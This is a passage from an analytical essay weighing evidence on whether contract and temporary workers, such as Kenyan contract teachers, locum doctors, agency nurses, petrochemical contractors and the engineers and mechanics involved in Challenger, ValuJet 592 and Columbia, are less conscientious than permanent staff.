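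If the gap is real, the teachers' visible qualities explain little of it. Bold and colleagues found that the ministry's teachers had, if anything, more education than the charity's. But the ministry was a worse employer. Its teachers waited an average of three months for late pay, compared with two months for the charity's teachers, and the pupils of teachers who waited longer tended to improve less. The ministry's schools were also less likely to receive a monitoring visit.

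A political dispute over contract teachers may have mattered more. During the trial, the government hired 18,000 other contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued and went on strike until the government agreed to make them permanent. The teachers in the trial weren't part of that deal, but 38% of those under the ministry felt the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of those under the charity. Among the ministry's teachers, contact with the union was associated with smaller gains in test scores. Bold and colleagues suggest that these teachers had come to expect a permanent job however well they taught, and estimate that the dispute accounts for about half of the gap.

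That estimate depends on correlations among about a hundred teachers, so it could easily be wrong. If it is roughly right, the hope of a permanent post seems to motivate people only while they think they might not get one. That counts against the view that the contract teachers were working from a professional ethos, which shouldn't weaken when a job becomes more secure.

Teachers in the trial were also randomly offered either 5,000 or 9,000 shillings a month. Higher pay made no difference to test scores on average. Scores rose by about 0.4 standard deviations where higher pay was combined with training for parents in overseeing the teacher, but only 16 schools had both. A higher fee alone probably won't make contractors much more careful.

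### Whether an oath can commit a stranger

The Kenyan programmes changed teachers' incentives, whereas an oath is supposed to change what people feel bound to do. Oaths cost almost nothing, so one that worked would be very useful to anyone who hires strangers for short periods.

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test, reported in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants played a game in which they could make more money by evading tax. Some first took one of 21 oaths, which 44 researchers had proposed and selected, while others took none.

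Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The participants had no employer, no colleagues and no shared culture, and they were there for the money. Yet an oath of a few sentences made some of them behave more honestly even though it cost them money. This is decent evidence that a commitment can form without long membership of one body.

This is a very limited commitment, however. The participants took the oath just before the game, so the result is weak evidence of how they would have behaved four months later. Honesty cost them a small sum, and nobody was angry with them for it. They also only had to tell the truth about their own money, whereas the engineer at the chemical plant has to volunteer bad news about somebody else's valve. The measured effect of the best of the 21 oaths is probably somewhat inflated too, because which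 oath ranks first depends partly on luck.

The wording of the oath mattered, but neither experts nor lay people could reliably predict which oaths would work best. The researchers still recommend oaths as "low-key, cost-effective interventions", according to the BPS Research Digest. That seems fair as long as the organisation tests its oath first, because 11 of the 21 oaths had no significant effect, even though experts had helped to choose all 21.

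Earlier research on honour codes is a reason for caution. Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported in 2008 that students cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but Verschuere and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the experiment in many laboratories in 2018. In 2012, Shu and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top instead of at the bottom. Kristal and colleagues, who included the original researchers, failed to find this effect in six further experiments published in 2020. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments.

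These failures are evidence against moral reminders and signature placement more than against oaths. Kristal and colleagues mainly tested where people should sign, not whether a promise has any effect. Still, a manager who redesigned the company's forms in 2013 because of a striking result would have wasted the effort. The newer study deserves more trust because it is much larger and tested many oaths at once, although it too covers only one game.

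### Bankers who remember that they are bankers

An oath gives someone a new commitment. Other experiments have reminded people of an identity they already had, and the results were less encouraging.

In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) studied employees of a large international bank. They randomly assigned the employees to answer questions about either their work in banking or an unrelated topic. The employees then tossed coins in private and reported the results, knowing that some outcomes paid money. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but lying can be detected in a group's combined results. If 100 people toss a coin ten times each and report 600 winning tosses, when chance would give about 500, some of them almost certainly cheated.

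In an experiment by Cohn and colleagues, bankers who hadn't been thinking about their work were honest on average, but those who had just answered questions about it were more dishonest. In similar experiments with students and with employees from other industries, reminders of work or of banking didn't make participants more dishonest. The researchers blame the bankers' dishonesty on the prevailing culture of the banking industry.

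In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal says the key question is whether the culture makes bankers dishonest or dishonest people choose banking. The experiment partly answers this. Because the reminder was assigned at random, selection can't explain the difference between the two groups of bankers. But the experiment can't show where they learned to connect banking with cheating. They may have learned it at the bank, or arrived with that picture of the industry and found it attractive.

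The finding also doesn't seem to apply to bankers in general. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) ran the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty after the reminder. The first bank may have had an unusually bad culture, or the first result may have been partly due to chance. Banks with something to hide may also refuse to take part. These studies don't show that bankers are dishonest, or even that most banks make them so.

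The evidence still supports the more modest claim that reminding people of an identity can make them behave worse if that identity carries bad norms, as Akerlof and Kranton's model would predict. Maréchal and colleagues also found that prison inmates cheated more in a coin-tossing game when reminded of their criminal past.

This complicates the view that contractors would be safer if they were absorbed into the client's culture. The employees of the large international bank were insiders, and identifying as insiders apparently made them less honest. A contractor who kept some distance from that bank might have remained more honest, but one hoping for a permanent job might have copied its habits especially quickly. Neither team set out to compare contractors with permanent bankers, so their experiments don't show which is more likely.

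According to Chicago Booth's *How banking industry breeds dishonesty*, Cohn and colleagues proposed that bankers take an oath like the Hippocratic Oath and receive ethics training, but thought it most important to change the financial incentives that encourage dishonesty. Changing incentives seems most important for contract engineers too, because an oath wouldn't change who decides whether to renew their contracts.

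## Patient outcomes and injury rates under temporary staffing

A tax game can test whether people keep an oath, but nobody gets hurt if they break it. Records from hospitals and hazardous plants allow much larger comparisons with real consequences, because these workplaces already count deaths and injuries and sometimes record which staff were temporary. However, those staff were not assigned at random, and organisations may use temporary workers for their most dangerous jobs.

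### Locums in American hospitals

In December 2017, the medical journal *JAMA* published what is probably the largest comparison of locums with permanent doctors, by Daniel Blumenthal and colleagues. The study used records of 1.8 million hospital admissions between 2009 and 2014 from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over. Locums provided care in nearly 40,000 of these. According to Harvard Medical School's *When the Doctor's Away*, the study compared doctors who had similar patients at similar hospitals. The death rates below come from that account, and the other figures come from the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

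| Outcome | Locums' patients | Permanent doctors' patients |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Medicare spending under Part B, which covers doctors' services | $1,836 | $1,712 |
| Average length of stay | 5.64 days | 5.21 days |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 22.8% | 23.83% |

The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from about 40,000 locum admissions puts the true difference between two fewer and four more deaths per 1,000 patients with locums. The study is therefore good evidence that locums are not a serious danger to hospital patients in general, but weaker evidence that they do no harm, since four more deaths per 1,000 would mean about 160 extra deaths in this group.

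The other differences are statistically significant. Locums' patients stayed about 8% longer and cost about 7% more. Harvard Medical School reports that locums may never have used the hospital's electronic records or dealt with the local facilities that take patients after discharge. Even a conscientious doctor who doesn't know which nursing home has a free bed will probably keep a patient another night. The longer stays might also explain why slightly fewer patients came back, but that is a guess.

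In hospitals that seldom used locums, however, locums' patients were more likely to die than permanent doctors' patients. *Substitute Physicians Are Safe for Patients, Study Shows* (Shute, 2017) gives an adjusted death rate of 11.63% for locums' patients in the third of hospitals that relied on locums least. The useful comparison is with permanent doctors' patients at the same hospitals rather than with the overall 8.7%, because these hospitals may have had sicker patients. They also supplied relatively few of the locum cases, so chance affected their figures more than it affected the overall result.

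Blumenthal suggested that hospitals that rarely use locums may be remote, short of money or without good ways to help a temporary doctor fit in. The last explanation matches what locums and their colleagues say about the importance of familiarity. A hospital that has a new locum every month probably has a password and a map ready. A lack of professional ethos explains the pattern less well, because careless locums have no obvious reason to prefer hospitals that rarely need them, although a remote hospital may have to accept whoever is willing to come.

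The study may not cover the shortest placements. A later review of research on locums describes it as limited to those who provided at least 60 days of care. If so, it left out doctors who come for a week and don't have time to learn their way around the workplace, and its reassuring result may not apply to them.

But Medicare's billing rules suggest that Blumenthal and colleagues included short placements and missed long ones. CGS Medicare (2012), a company that processes Medicare claims, explains that a locum's services go on the regular doctor's bill with a special code, and that a locum may provide them for no more than 60 days in a row. Blumenthal and colleagues seem to have looked for this code, since they counted how many regular doctors had a substitute (about one in ten). A hospital that wants to hire a locum for a week needs to know which description of the study is correct before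 it relies on the result.

### Locums in England

There is surprisingly little other evidence of this kind. English researchers searched for work on the quality and safety of locums in April 2018 and found only eight empirical studies that they thought worth including, mostly small surveys or interviews. Another 34 papers discussed the subject without presenting new evidence of this kind, and many included complaints about inadequate checks, inductions and supervision. Although people had clearly been worried about locums for years, hardly anyone had measured patient outcomes.

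The wider project by Allen and colleagues later filled part of this gap. They compared prescribing, tests and referrals in English general practice, and also tracked what patients did after a consultation. Within seven days, patients who had seen a locum were less likely to return to the practice but more likely to go to a hospital emergency department. They were no more or less likely to be admitted to hospital.

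The extra emergency department visits after locum consultations could mean that locums missed problems, so patients had to seek help elsewhere. Or practices may have given locums more of the urgent appointments, and those patients would have needed emergency care more often whoever saw them. Patients may also have gone to the emergency department because they didn't expect to see the same doctor again. Admissions did not differ, which suggests that most of the extra visits weren't for serious illness, although admission also depends on the hospital doctor's judgment. Allen and colleagues urge great caution.

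They also found that locums prescribed hypnotics (sleeping pills) less often than permanent doctors did, even though they prescribed more opioids and antibiotics. If locums simply prescribed whatever would end the consultation quickly, we would expect them to prescribe more sleeping pills too, so carelessness alone is a poor explanation for the pattern.

The researchers had hoped to make a similar comparison at two hospitals, Salford Royal and Bradford Royal Infirmary. They had trouble getting the records out of the hospitals' computer systems and then couldn't reliably tell which activity belonged to locums. *Comparing the clinical practice and prescribing safety of locum and permanent doctors* says that poor routine data partly explain the lack of good evidence about locums. A hospital with this problem would also struggle to notice if its locums were doing badly.

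National averages can also hide wide variation in locum use. Locums supplied about 4.4% of medical staffing in NHS trusts, but the share ranged from under 1% to almost 16%. In general practice, it ranged from 1% to almost 31% between areas. Allen and colleagues found that smaller trusts and practices relied more on locums. A patient at a small practice with many locums may therefore have a different experience from the average patient for reasons that have little to do with the locums' ability.

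### Agency nurses and badly run hospitals

In *Supplemental Nurse Staffing in Hospitals and Quality of Care* (2007), Linda Aiken and her colleagues found that temporary nurses in American hospitals had qualifications similar to those of permanent nurses. Hospitals with more temporary nurses had more problems with quality of care, but they were also worse places to work, and this explained the link.

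Aiken and colleagues studied deaths at 665 hospitals in four states in *Hospital Use of Agency-Employed Supplemental Nurses and Patient Mortality and Failure to Rescue* (2013). Hospitals with more agency nurses appeared to have higher death rates. The link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for each hospital's work environment, such as whether managers support nurses and whether nurses and doctors work well together.

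An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a well-run hospital and a badly run one each treat 10,000 patients. In the well-run hospital 2% of patients die, and in the badly run one 4% die, regardless of who nurses them. Permanent nurses tend to leave the badly run hospital, so agency nurses look after 40% of its patients, compared with 10% at the well-run hospital.

| Hospital | Agency nurses' patients | Deaths | Permanent nurses' patients | Deaths |
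|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 9,000 | 180 (2%) |
| Badly run | 4,000 | 160 (4%) | 6,000 | 240 (4%) |
| Both | 5,000 | 180 (3.6%) | 15,000 | 420 (2.8%) |

In this example, management causes the extra deaths, so replacing every agency nurse with an equally able permanent one would save nobody. The bottom row alone still suggests that agency nurses' patients were 29% more likely to die.

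Adjusting for the work environment is therefore reasonable, but it can hide harm that temporary staffing causes by making that environment worse. Suppose that heavy use of agency nurses raised the second hospital's death rate from 3% to 4% by wearing out the permanent nurses, who had to keep stopping to explain things. The use of agency nurses would then have caused 100 extra deaths, but the table would look the same, and a researcher who compared nurses within each hospital would still find no difference.

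The fall in attendance among permanent teachers in the Kenyan trial is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Aiken and colleagues' studies compared hospitals at a single point in time, so they can't show whether the bad environment or the agency nurses came first. Their results are still a strong reason not to blame the nurses' characters, because under either explanation the cause is how the hospital runs its staffing.

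### Hospitals over several years

*Increased Utilization of Overtime and Agency Nurses and Patient Safety* (Pittman, Tiunn and colleagues, 2025) uses staffing and safety records to follow 70 American hospitals from 2019 to 2022. The pandemic raised agency nurses' share of registered nurses' hours from 1.9% in 2019 to 13.5% in 2021.

Hospitals with more agency nursing had more pressure ulcers, which are wounds from lying in one position for too long. Pressure ulcers are a good outcome to study because preventing them takes regular care that is easy to skip. A 10% increase in agency hours was associated with a 0.79% higher risk of ulcers. This effect is very small. At the rate late in the pandemic (1.32 ulcers per 1,000 discharges), it would mean about one extra case per 100,000 discharges.

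The researchers also estimated a threshold above which the harm became worse. Using more than about five and a half minutes of agency nursing per patient per day was associated with a 6.44% increase in ulcers, and exceeding a similar threshold for overtime was associated with a 2.09% increase. Nurses working overtime already know the hospital, so tiredness or short staffing may explain part of both results.

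Pittman and colleagues tested ten kinds of harm and found a significant link with agency hours for two of them, bleeding around surgery and ulcers. Both findings call for caution because, even if agency nurses had no effect on any of these harms, ten independent tests would produce at least one such link about 40% of the time and two or more about 9% of the time. The result for ulcers is the stronger of the two, but neither would remain significant after a common, strict correction for running ten tests.

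The other reason is a less noticeable result in the same analysis. Each additional hour of agency nursing per patient per day was associated with an 80% higher rate of ulcers, but each additional hour from nursing assistants was associated with a rate 2.75 times as high. Assistants help turn patients in bed, which prevents ulcers, so they are very unlikely to be causing them. Hospitals probably assign more assistants when they have more patients who can't move. The researchers adjusted for the number of ulcers they would expect from patients' conditions, but the adjustment apparently missed something, and it may have missed it for agency nurses too.

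### When the alternative is an empty shift

Dall'Ora, Maruotti and Griffiths (2020), in *Temporary staffing and patient death in acute care hospitals*, followed patients at a single English hospital trust and recorded how much temporary nursing they received each day. Patients who had days with heavy use of temporary registered nurses were more likely to die. Pittman and colleagues cite two English studies that link greater use of agency nurses to higher mortality and unmet care needs.

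These findings are harder to attribute to bad hospitals hiring more agency nurses. If all the wards belong to the same trust, the comparison is partly between better and worse days under the same senior managers. But a day with many temporary nurses is rarely normal, since a regular nurse may be ill or the ward may have more patients than usual.

A fair comparison also depends on what the ward would have done without the temporary nurse. Suppose that 3% of patients die when a ward has all its permanent nurses, 3.6% when one nurse is missing, and 3.2% when an agency nurse fills the gap. A researcher who compared agency-nurse days to fully staffed days would find two extra deaths per 1,000 patients. But the shift would otherwise have been one nurse short, so the agency nurse prevented four deaths per 1,000.

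Wolbers, van Oostveen and colleagues (2026), in *Nurse staffing models that rely on employment of temporary nurses*, reviewed 49 studies, starting from the theory that relying on nurses who don't know the ward disrupts care and overburdens permanent staff. The evidence partly supported this theory, mainly where wards were already short of nurses. Temporary nurses offset some, but not all, of the harm from low staffing.

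Wolbers and colleagues also found support for a rival theory, in which temporary nurses are an advantage if the work environment is supportive. Nurses who have worked in many places may know things that the permanent staff don't, but they can use that experience only if someone tells them about the patients and the ward. The researchers therefore recommend quick inductions. To check their theories, they consulted six managers and directors but only one agency nurse, so the advice may reflect what managers believe more than what temporary nurses need.

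How heavily a ward uses agency nurses matters a good deal. One agency nurse among nine permanent ones can ask any of them where the equipment is. If seven of the ten are agency nurses, the three permanent nurses have to answer everyone's questions while looking after their own patients. Heavy use could therefore make a safe ward unsafe even if every agency nurse were as able and committed as the first.

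### Contract workers in petrochemical plants

The person hurt by a nursing mistake is usually the patient, but a mistake in a petrochemical plant may hurt both the worker who makes it and everyone nearby. On 23 October 1989, an explosion at Phillips Petroleum's plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. The explosion increased concern that plants were relying too much on contract workers, and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) commissioned a study.

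*Managing Workplace Safety and Health* (1991), published by the John Gray Institute at Lamar University in Texas, drew on surveys of managers and workers and on visits to plants. Kochan, Smith, Wells and Rebitzer, who took part, described the research for a wider audience in *Human Resource Strategies and Contingent Workers* (1994). Contract workers generally had less education and experience than the plants' own employees and received less safety training. They also had more injuries.

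Inexperience may explain some of those injuries, but plants also used contractors for much of their maintenance and renovation, which can be more dangerous than monitoring normal operations. It is more useful to ask who trained and supervised the contract workers, because a plant can change that.

The economist James Rebitzer concluded in *Job Safety and Contract Workers in the Petrochemical Industry* (1995) that training and supervising contract workers did more to prevent accidents when the plant did it than when the contractor did. That makes sense, since the plant's staff know which pipes carry flammable gas. Yet plants often left both jobs to the contractor.

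Rebitzer attributed this to the law. An American company generally isn't responsible for the negligence of an independent contractor it hires, but it may be if it keeps control over how the contractor does the work. Plants also feared, as technology firms later did, that a court would treat them as the contract workers' employer. At the plants, keeping their distance from contract workers meant that people didn't learn about hazards that could kill them.

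A plant can have a strong incentive not to supervise even when supervision is clearly worth its cost. In this invented example, an accident costs $2 million in total, and the plant can halve the risk by spending $20,000 on supervision. The plant pays a quarter of the damage if it does not supervise, but all of it if it does.

| | Plant keeps its distance | Plant supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 4% | 2% |
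| Expected cost of accidents to everyone | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of supervision | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total expected cost to everyone | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected cost to the plant alone | $20,000 | $60,000 |

Supervision saves $20,000 overall but costs the plant $40,000 more. A manager who considers only the plant's own costs will choose not to supervise and will accept twice as many accidents.

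Some managers will supervise contracted workers despite legal advice because they don't want anyone to die, and OSHA has given plants explicit duties towards contractors since 1992. But Rebitzer's argument still matters for judging contracted workers. If the people who know the hazards avoid supervising these workers on legal advice, a higher injury rate is weak evidence that the workers don't care about safety.

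The engineer at the chemical plant could be in the same position. If the manager avoids explaining how the vessel works for fear of directing a contractor, the engineer may have the wrong maximum pressure and never realise that the relief valve is too small. Someone who found the mistake later might call it negligence, even if the engineer had checked everything the plant provided.

### Being new more often

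Contract workers may also get injured because they are new to a site more often. *Trial by Fire* (Breslin and Smith, 2006), a study of injury claims in Ontario, Canada, found a much higher risk in the first month of a job than after a year. Permanent employees face this early risk too, but contract workers may face it several times a year.

Suppose a worker's risk of injury is four times as high in the first month at a site and then drops to its normal level. Over two years, a new permanent employee will have one high-risk month and 23 normal ones. A contractor who moves every six months will have four high-risk months and 20 normal ones, and should therefore have a third more injuries than the employee. A contractor who moves every month is always at high risk and should have more than three and a half times as many injuries as the employee.

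These three workers could be equally careful. A contractor who has maintained the same plant for ten years may know it better than most of its employees, and an average that includes people who arrived last week will overstate the risk that contractor poses.

Studies of temporary agency workers in Washington State fit this explanation reasonably well. *Temporary Workers in Washington State* (Smith, Silverstein and colleagues, 2010) found that agency workers made more injury claims than people in ordinary jobs, particularly in construction and manufacturing. *Factors Underlying Observed Injury Rate Differences Between Temporary Workers and Permanent Peers* (Foley, 2017) found that injured temporary workers reported less safety training than injured permanent workers. These reports relied partly on memory, and injured people may be more likely to remember gaps in their training, but they agree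 with the findings from the petrochemical plants.

### How contracting changes the count

Injury rates also depend on whose injuries an organisation counts. Under OSHA's rules, an American company records injuries to its own employees and to other workers it supervises day to day. If a contractor's foreman supervises the crew, the contractor records their injuries. A plant therefore has another reason not to supervise contract workers, because supervising them would put their injuries in its own log.

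Contracting out dangerous jobs can make a plant look safer and its contract workers look reckless, even if nobody's risk has changed. Suppose 800 of a plant's 1,000 workers do ordinary jobs, in which 1% get hurt each year, and 200 do dangerous jobs, in which 10% get hurt. The plant records 28 injuries a year, a rate of 2.8%. If it then hands the dangerous jobs to a contractor who does them in exactly the same way, the plant's rate falls to 1% and the contractor's is 10%.

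Comparisons in mining need care because contractors may do different work from the mine operator's own employees. Muzaffar and colleagues (2013), in *Factors Associated With Fatal Mining Injuries Among Contractors and Operators*, analysed injuries that American mines reported to the federal government between 1998 and 2007. An injured contractor was considerably more likely to have died than an injured employee of the mine operator.

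Contractors may well have had more dangerous jobs or less help when something went wrong, but hiding minor injuries could produce the same result. A death is hard to conceal, while a worker with a broken finger can say it happened at home. If contractors reported only half of their non-fatal injuries, the fatal share of their recorded injuries would be about twice the true figure. A contractor that wants the next job has a reason to hide injuries, and so does a worker who expects to be sent away after one.

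The nuclear industry provides a clear case of such concealment. In 2012, Japanese newspapers reported that an executive at Build-Up, a subcontractor at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant, had told workers to cover their dosimeters with lead. Dosimeters measure how much radiation workers have received, and those who reach the legal limit have to stop doing that work. The lead would have made their exposure look lower than it was. This case involves only one subcontractor, but it illustrates how good safety figures can result from less honest reporting of the danger.

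### Complaints and unreported incidents

Locums in Blumenthal and colleagues' study could have been more or less conscientious than other doctors, even though the two groups' patients died at nearly equal rates. A pharmacist may catch a careless locum's wrong dose, and a conscientious locum may lose a patient because nobody passed on an allergy.

Complaints and sanctions are more direct evidence of conduct, because they concern what a particular person did. Data from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, show that locums are more likely than other doctors to face complaints. The council is also more likely to investigate those complaints and to sanction the locums. This is some of the more worrying evidence about locums, especially the sanctions, which follow an investigation.

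But hospitals may treat the same mistake differently depending on who made it. A department head can speak privately to a permanent colleague and watch for improvement, but a formal complaint may be the only way to act on a mistake by a locum who is about to leave. Allen and colleagues found that people easily blamed locums when things went wrong, partly because locums had often left and couldn't defend themselves. The council has acknowledged that it lacks information about locums, so the figures can't show how much of the gap comes from worse conduct.

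Reporting one's own mistakes would be an even better sign of professional ethos, which includes a commitment to speak up about hazards. In *Locum doctors in English general practices*, practices with more permanent doctors were more likely to say that locums were worse than permanent doctors at reporting adverse events. However, this is the practices' opinion, not a count of reports, and clinical and non-clinical staff differed significantly in how they judged locums on this point. A locum may also fail to report an event because they can't log into the system that holds the form.

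Comparing permanent and agency nurses by the number of errors they report could be seriously misleading. Suppose that each group makes 50 medication errors in a year, and that the permanent nurses report 40 of them while the agency nurses report 15. The agency nurses would appear much safer in the hospital's records, even though both groups made the same number of errors. To measure the difference in reporting, the hospital would first need to give the agency nurses a working login for reporting errors. Someone would then need to review a random sample of patients' notes for errors and check which ones the nurses had reported.

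## Accident investigations involving contractors

Accident investigators' reports on the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, ValuJet flight 592 and the Boeing 737 MAX describe what contracted and permanent workers knew beforehand and what they did about it.

### Challenger (1986)

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under contract to NASA. Its engineers were contracted workers from NASA's point of view, though they were regular employees of Thiokol.

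The day before the launch, those engineers argued that it would be too cold to fly. The sequence below, in Eastern time, comes from the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). Marshall is the NASA centre that managed the boosters.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:30 pm | Engineers in Utah, including Roger Boisjoly, meet to discuss the forecast |
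| 5:45 pm | In a first conference call, Thiokol tells Marshall that NASA should delay the launch |
| 8:45 pm | In a second call, Thiokol's head of engineering, Bob Lund, recommends not launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest on any earlier flight |
| 10:30 pm | After Marshall's managers object, Thiokol leaves the call for a private discussion |
| 11:00 pm | Thiokol returns and recommends launching |
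| About 11:30 pm | Marshall's managers phone the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, about the ships that recover the boosters, but don't mention the O-rings |
| 11:38 am | Launch |

The engineers had the professional commitment. Boisjoly had inspected the boosters after the coldest earlier flight and found grease "black just like coal" between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. During the private discussion, his colleague Arnold Thompson went to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly then showed them his photographs. Both men stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, senior vice president Jerry Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the final decision without the engineers.

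Thiokol as a company had a good deal of power that evening. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by its recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against it. The engineers therefore needed only four Thiokol managers to stand by the recommendation, even if NASA disagreed. The engineers had no vote in the managers' decision.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had much effect on him and thought they probably affected engineers more than managers, but it was the managers who changed their minds. Lund's explanation is more convincing. Thiokol normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that it was unsafe, which nobody could do with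 the data they had. A contractor who wants to keep a client is probably more likely to accept this reversal without noticing it.

The engineers' opposition also had limits. Boisjoly testified that he would never take away management's right to decide. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke. The launch director, Gene Thomas, didn't know that Thiokol had objected, and said afterwards that he wouldn't have launched if he had known. A phone call to him might have saved the crew, and today's NSPE code seems to require a step like that. But the engineers could reasonably have thought they had already told NASA, since Marshall's managers had heard their whole case.

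Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing against the launch after the decision. He told Marshall's managers that he wouldn't want to be the person explaining it to a board of inquiry, and they replied that this wasn't his concern. McDonald also said that he refused to sign the recommendation to launch, and his colleague Joe Kilminster signed it instead.

NASA's permanent employees did no better. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had waived an O-ring launch restriction for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission also found that, years earlier, NASA had rejected its own engineers' judgement that the joint's design was unacceptable, and Thiokol had discounted worrying results from its own tests. Managers at both NASA and Thiokol had overruled engineers who saw the problem.

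A contractor's employee also can't assume that a clear warning will still be clear after managers have passed it on to the client. Rockwell, the contractor that built the orbiter, was worried that morning about ice on the launch pad. The president of its space transport division, who was in California, told his managers at the site to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. One of them told NASA only that Rockwell couldn't assure that it was safe, and NASA's director of shuttle engineering didn't take that as a refusal. The ice played no part in the accident.

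### ValuJet 592 (1996)

Thiokol's engineers could not withhold anything NASA needed for the launch. Aircraft mechanics have a small amount of power because they can withhold their signatures, which an airline needs to show that the work was done.

On 11 May 1996, ValuJet flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Its hold contained old oxygen generators, which supply passengers' emergency masks and can reach about 500°F when triggered. SabreTech, a maintenance vendor in Miami, had removed them from other ValuJet planes. The work card told mechanics to put a safety cap on every unused generator. SabreTech had no caps and fitted none, but mechanics signed the cards anyway. A clerk who didn't know what the generators were assumed they were empty, and they went to ValuJet labeled as empty. The NTSB, the American board that investigates air accidents,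 thought it very likely that caps would have prevented the crash.

The NTSB finished its investigation in August 1997. According to its *ValuJet592 Accident Report*, 587 people logged hours on the three planes that SabreTech was preparing for ValuJet. Of these, 145 were SabreTech employees and 442 (75%) came from outside companies. About 66% of the employees held a mechanic's licence, compared with 36% of the outside workers. The rules required a licence only for those directly in charge of maintenance, and SabreTech left the outside companies to check their workers' qualifications.

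These figures don't justify blaming the temporary mechanics. Three quarters of the workforce was temporary, so temporary workers would have been close to almost any mistake. The 587 people include many who never touched a generator, and the account of the false signatures gives the signers' jobs but not their employers.

Several people knew the caps were missing. A mechanic who signed one of the cards had heard a colleague raise the problem with a supervisor. The colleague said the supervisor told him the company had none, but the supervisor said nobody had ever mentioned them. An inspector also knew, and signed a related card after a lead mechanic assured him the parts department would deal with it. Staff were working 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, and SabreTech had agreed to credit ValuJet $2,500 for each day a plane was late.

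Both mechanics who signed the cards certified work that nobody had done, and no inspector had to check the cards. They failed at the most basic part of a professional ethos, which is keeping to the standard when nobody is looking. Both said they had been thinking about whether the plane was fit to fly, so they may have had a professional standard but applied it only to the aircraft in front of them, not to a box of discarded parts. That reading is charitable, and the mechanics had good reason to encourage it.

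Other workers at the same vendor behaved differently. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that a mechanic at SabreTech's Orlando site reinstalled a part that the machine shop had straightened, but refused to sign for it. The lead mechanic signed instead. Two colleagues wrote an anonymous letter to the general manager, who decided that the repair was acceptable. The mechanic then told the pilots who were due to fly the plane. This took courage, even though it happened six months after the crash, when everyone at SabreTech had reason to be nervous. As with McDonald, the refusal to sign had little effect because someone more senior was willing to do it, but telling the pilots got the warning to people who could decline to fly.

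ValuJet's three technical representatives at SabreTech in Miami were also contractors. One noticed that the generators had no caps. He warned mechanics that the generators were dangerous and repeatedly asked SabreTech to move a box of them, which by his account took more than three weeks. SabreTech's managers denied that he had spoken to them. He seems to have cared about the hazard and persisted, but he never mentioned the missing caps or found out where the box had gone.

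The NTSB divided responsibility between the vendor, the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator.

| Party | Treated as a cause | Treated as a contributing factor |
|---|---|---|
| SabreTech | Did not properly prepare, package and identify the generators | – |
| ValuJet | Did not properly oversee its contract maintenance | Did not make sure that its own and SabreTech's staff knew it couldn't carry hazardous materials |
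| FAA | Did not require smoke detectors and fire suppression in this type of hold | Did not adequately monitor ValuJet's maintenance or SabreTech, or respond to earlier generator fires |

This division was partly a matter of judgement. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), the staff's first draft named the shortcomings of the FAA and SabreTech as the probable causes and gave ValuJet's failings less weight. The final version seems fairer. ValuJet chose to contract out the work, and the investigators held that an airline remains responsible for safety when it does so. The FAA's inspector for SabreTech in Miami was also responsible for 30 other organisations, so ValuJet couldn't reasonably expect the regulator to do the checking.

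### Columbia (2003)

An organisation can check a vendor's work only if it employs people who understand that work. NASA had been losing such people for years when Columbia broke up returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during the launch. Hal Gehman, who chaired the investigation, also named an organisational cause, "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

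In 1996 NASA signed a contract that handed much of the shuttle's daily operation to United Space Alliance, a company jointly owned by two of NASA's large contractors. NASA's staff inspected less of the work directly and relied more on reviewing the contractor's information about it. Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003) reports that one of the investigators' concerns was that privatisation and performance incentives may have affected safety and the independence of testing.

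The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced the accident partly to turbulent post-Cold War policies. It concluded that job cuts and outsourcing had stripped NASA of experienced people with hands-on knowledge of the shuttle, which left it less able to oversee safety. José Garcia, a NASA engineer, had warned President Clinton of this danger in 1995. At the launch site, a team of NASA engineers and a team of contractors had checked each other's work, and Garcia thought that ending this arrangement to save money would endanger crews. His argument is a good one, and it doesn't count against using contractors, since he wanted to keep both teams.

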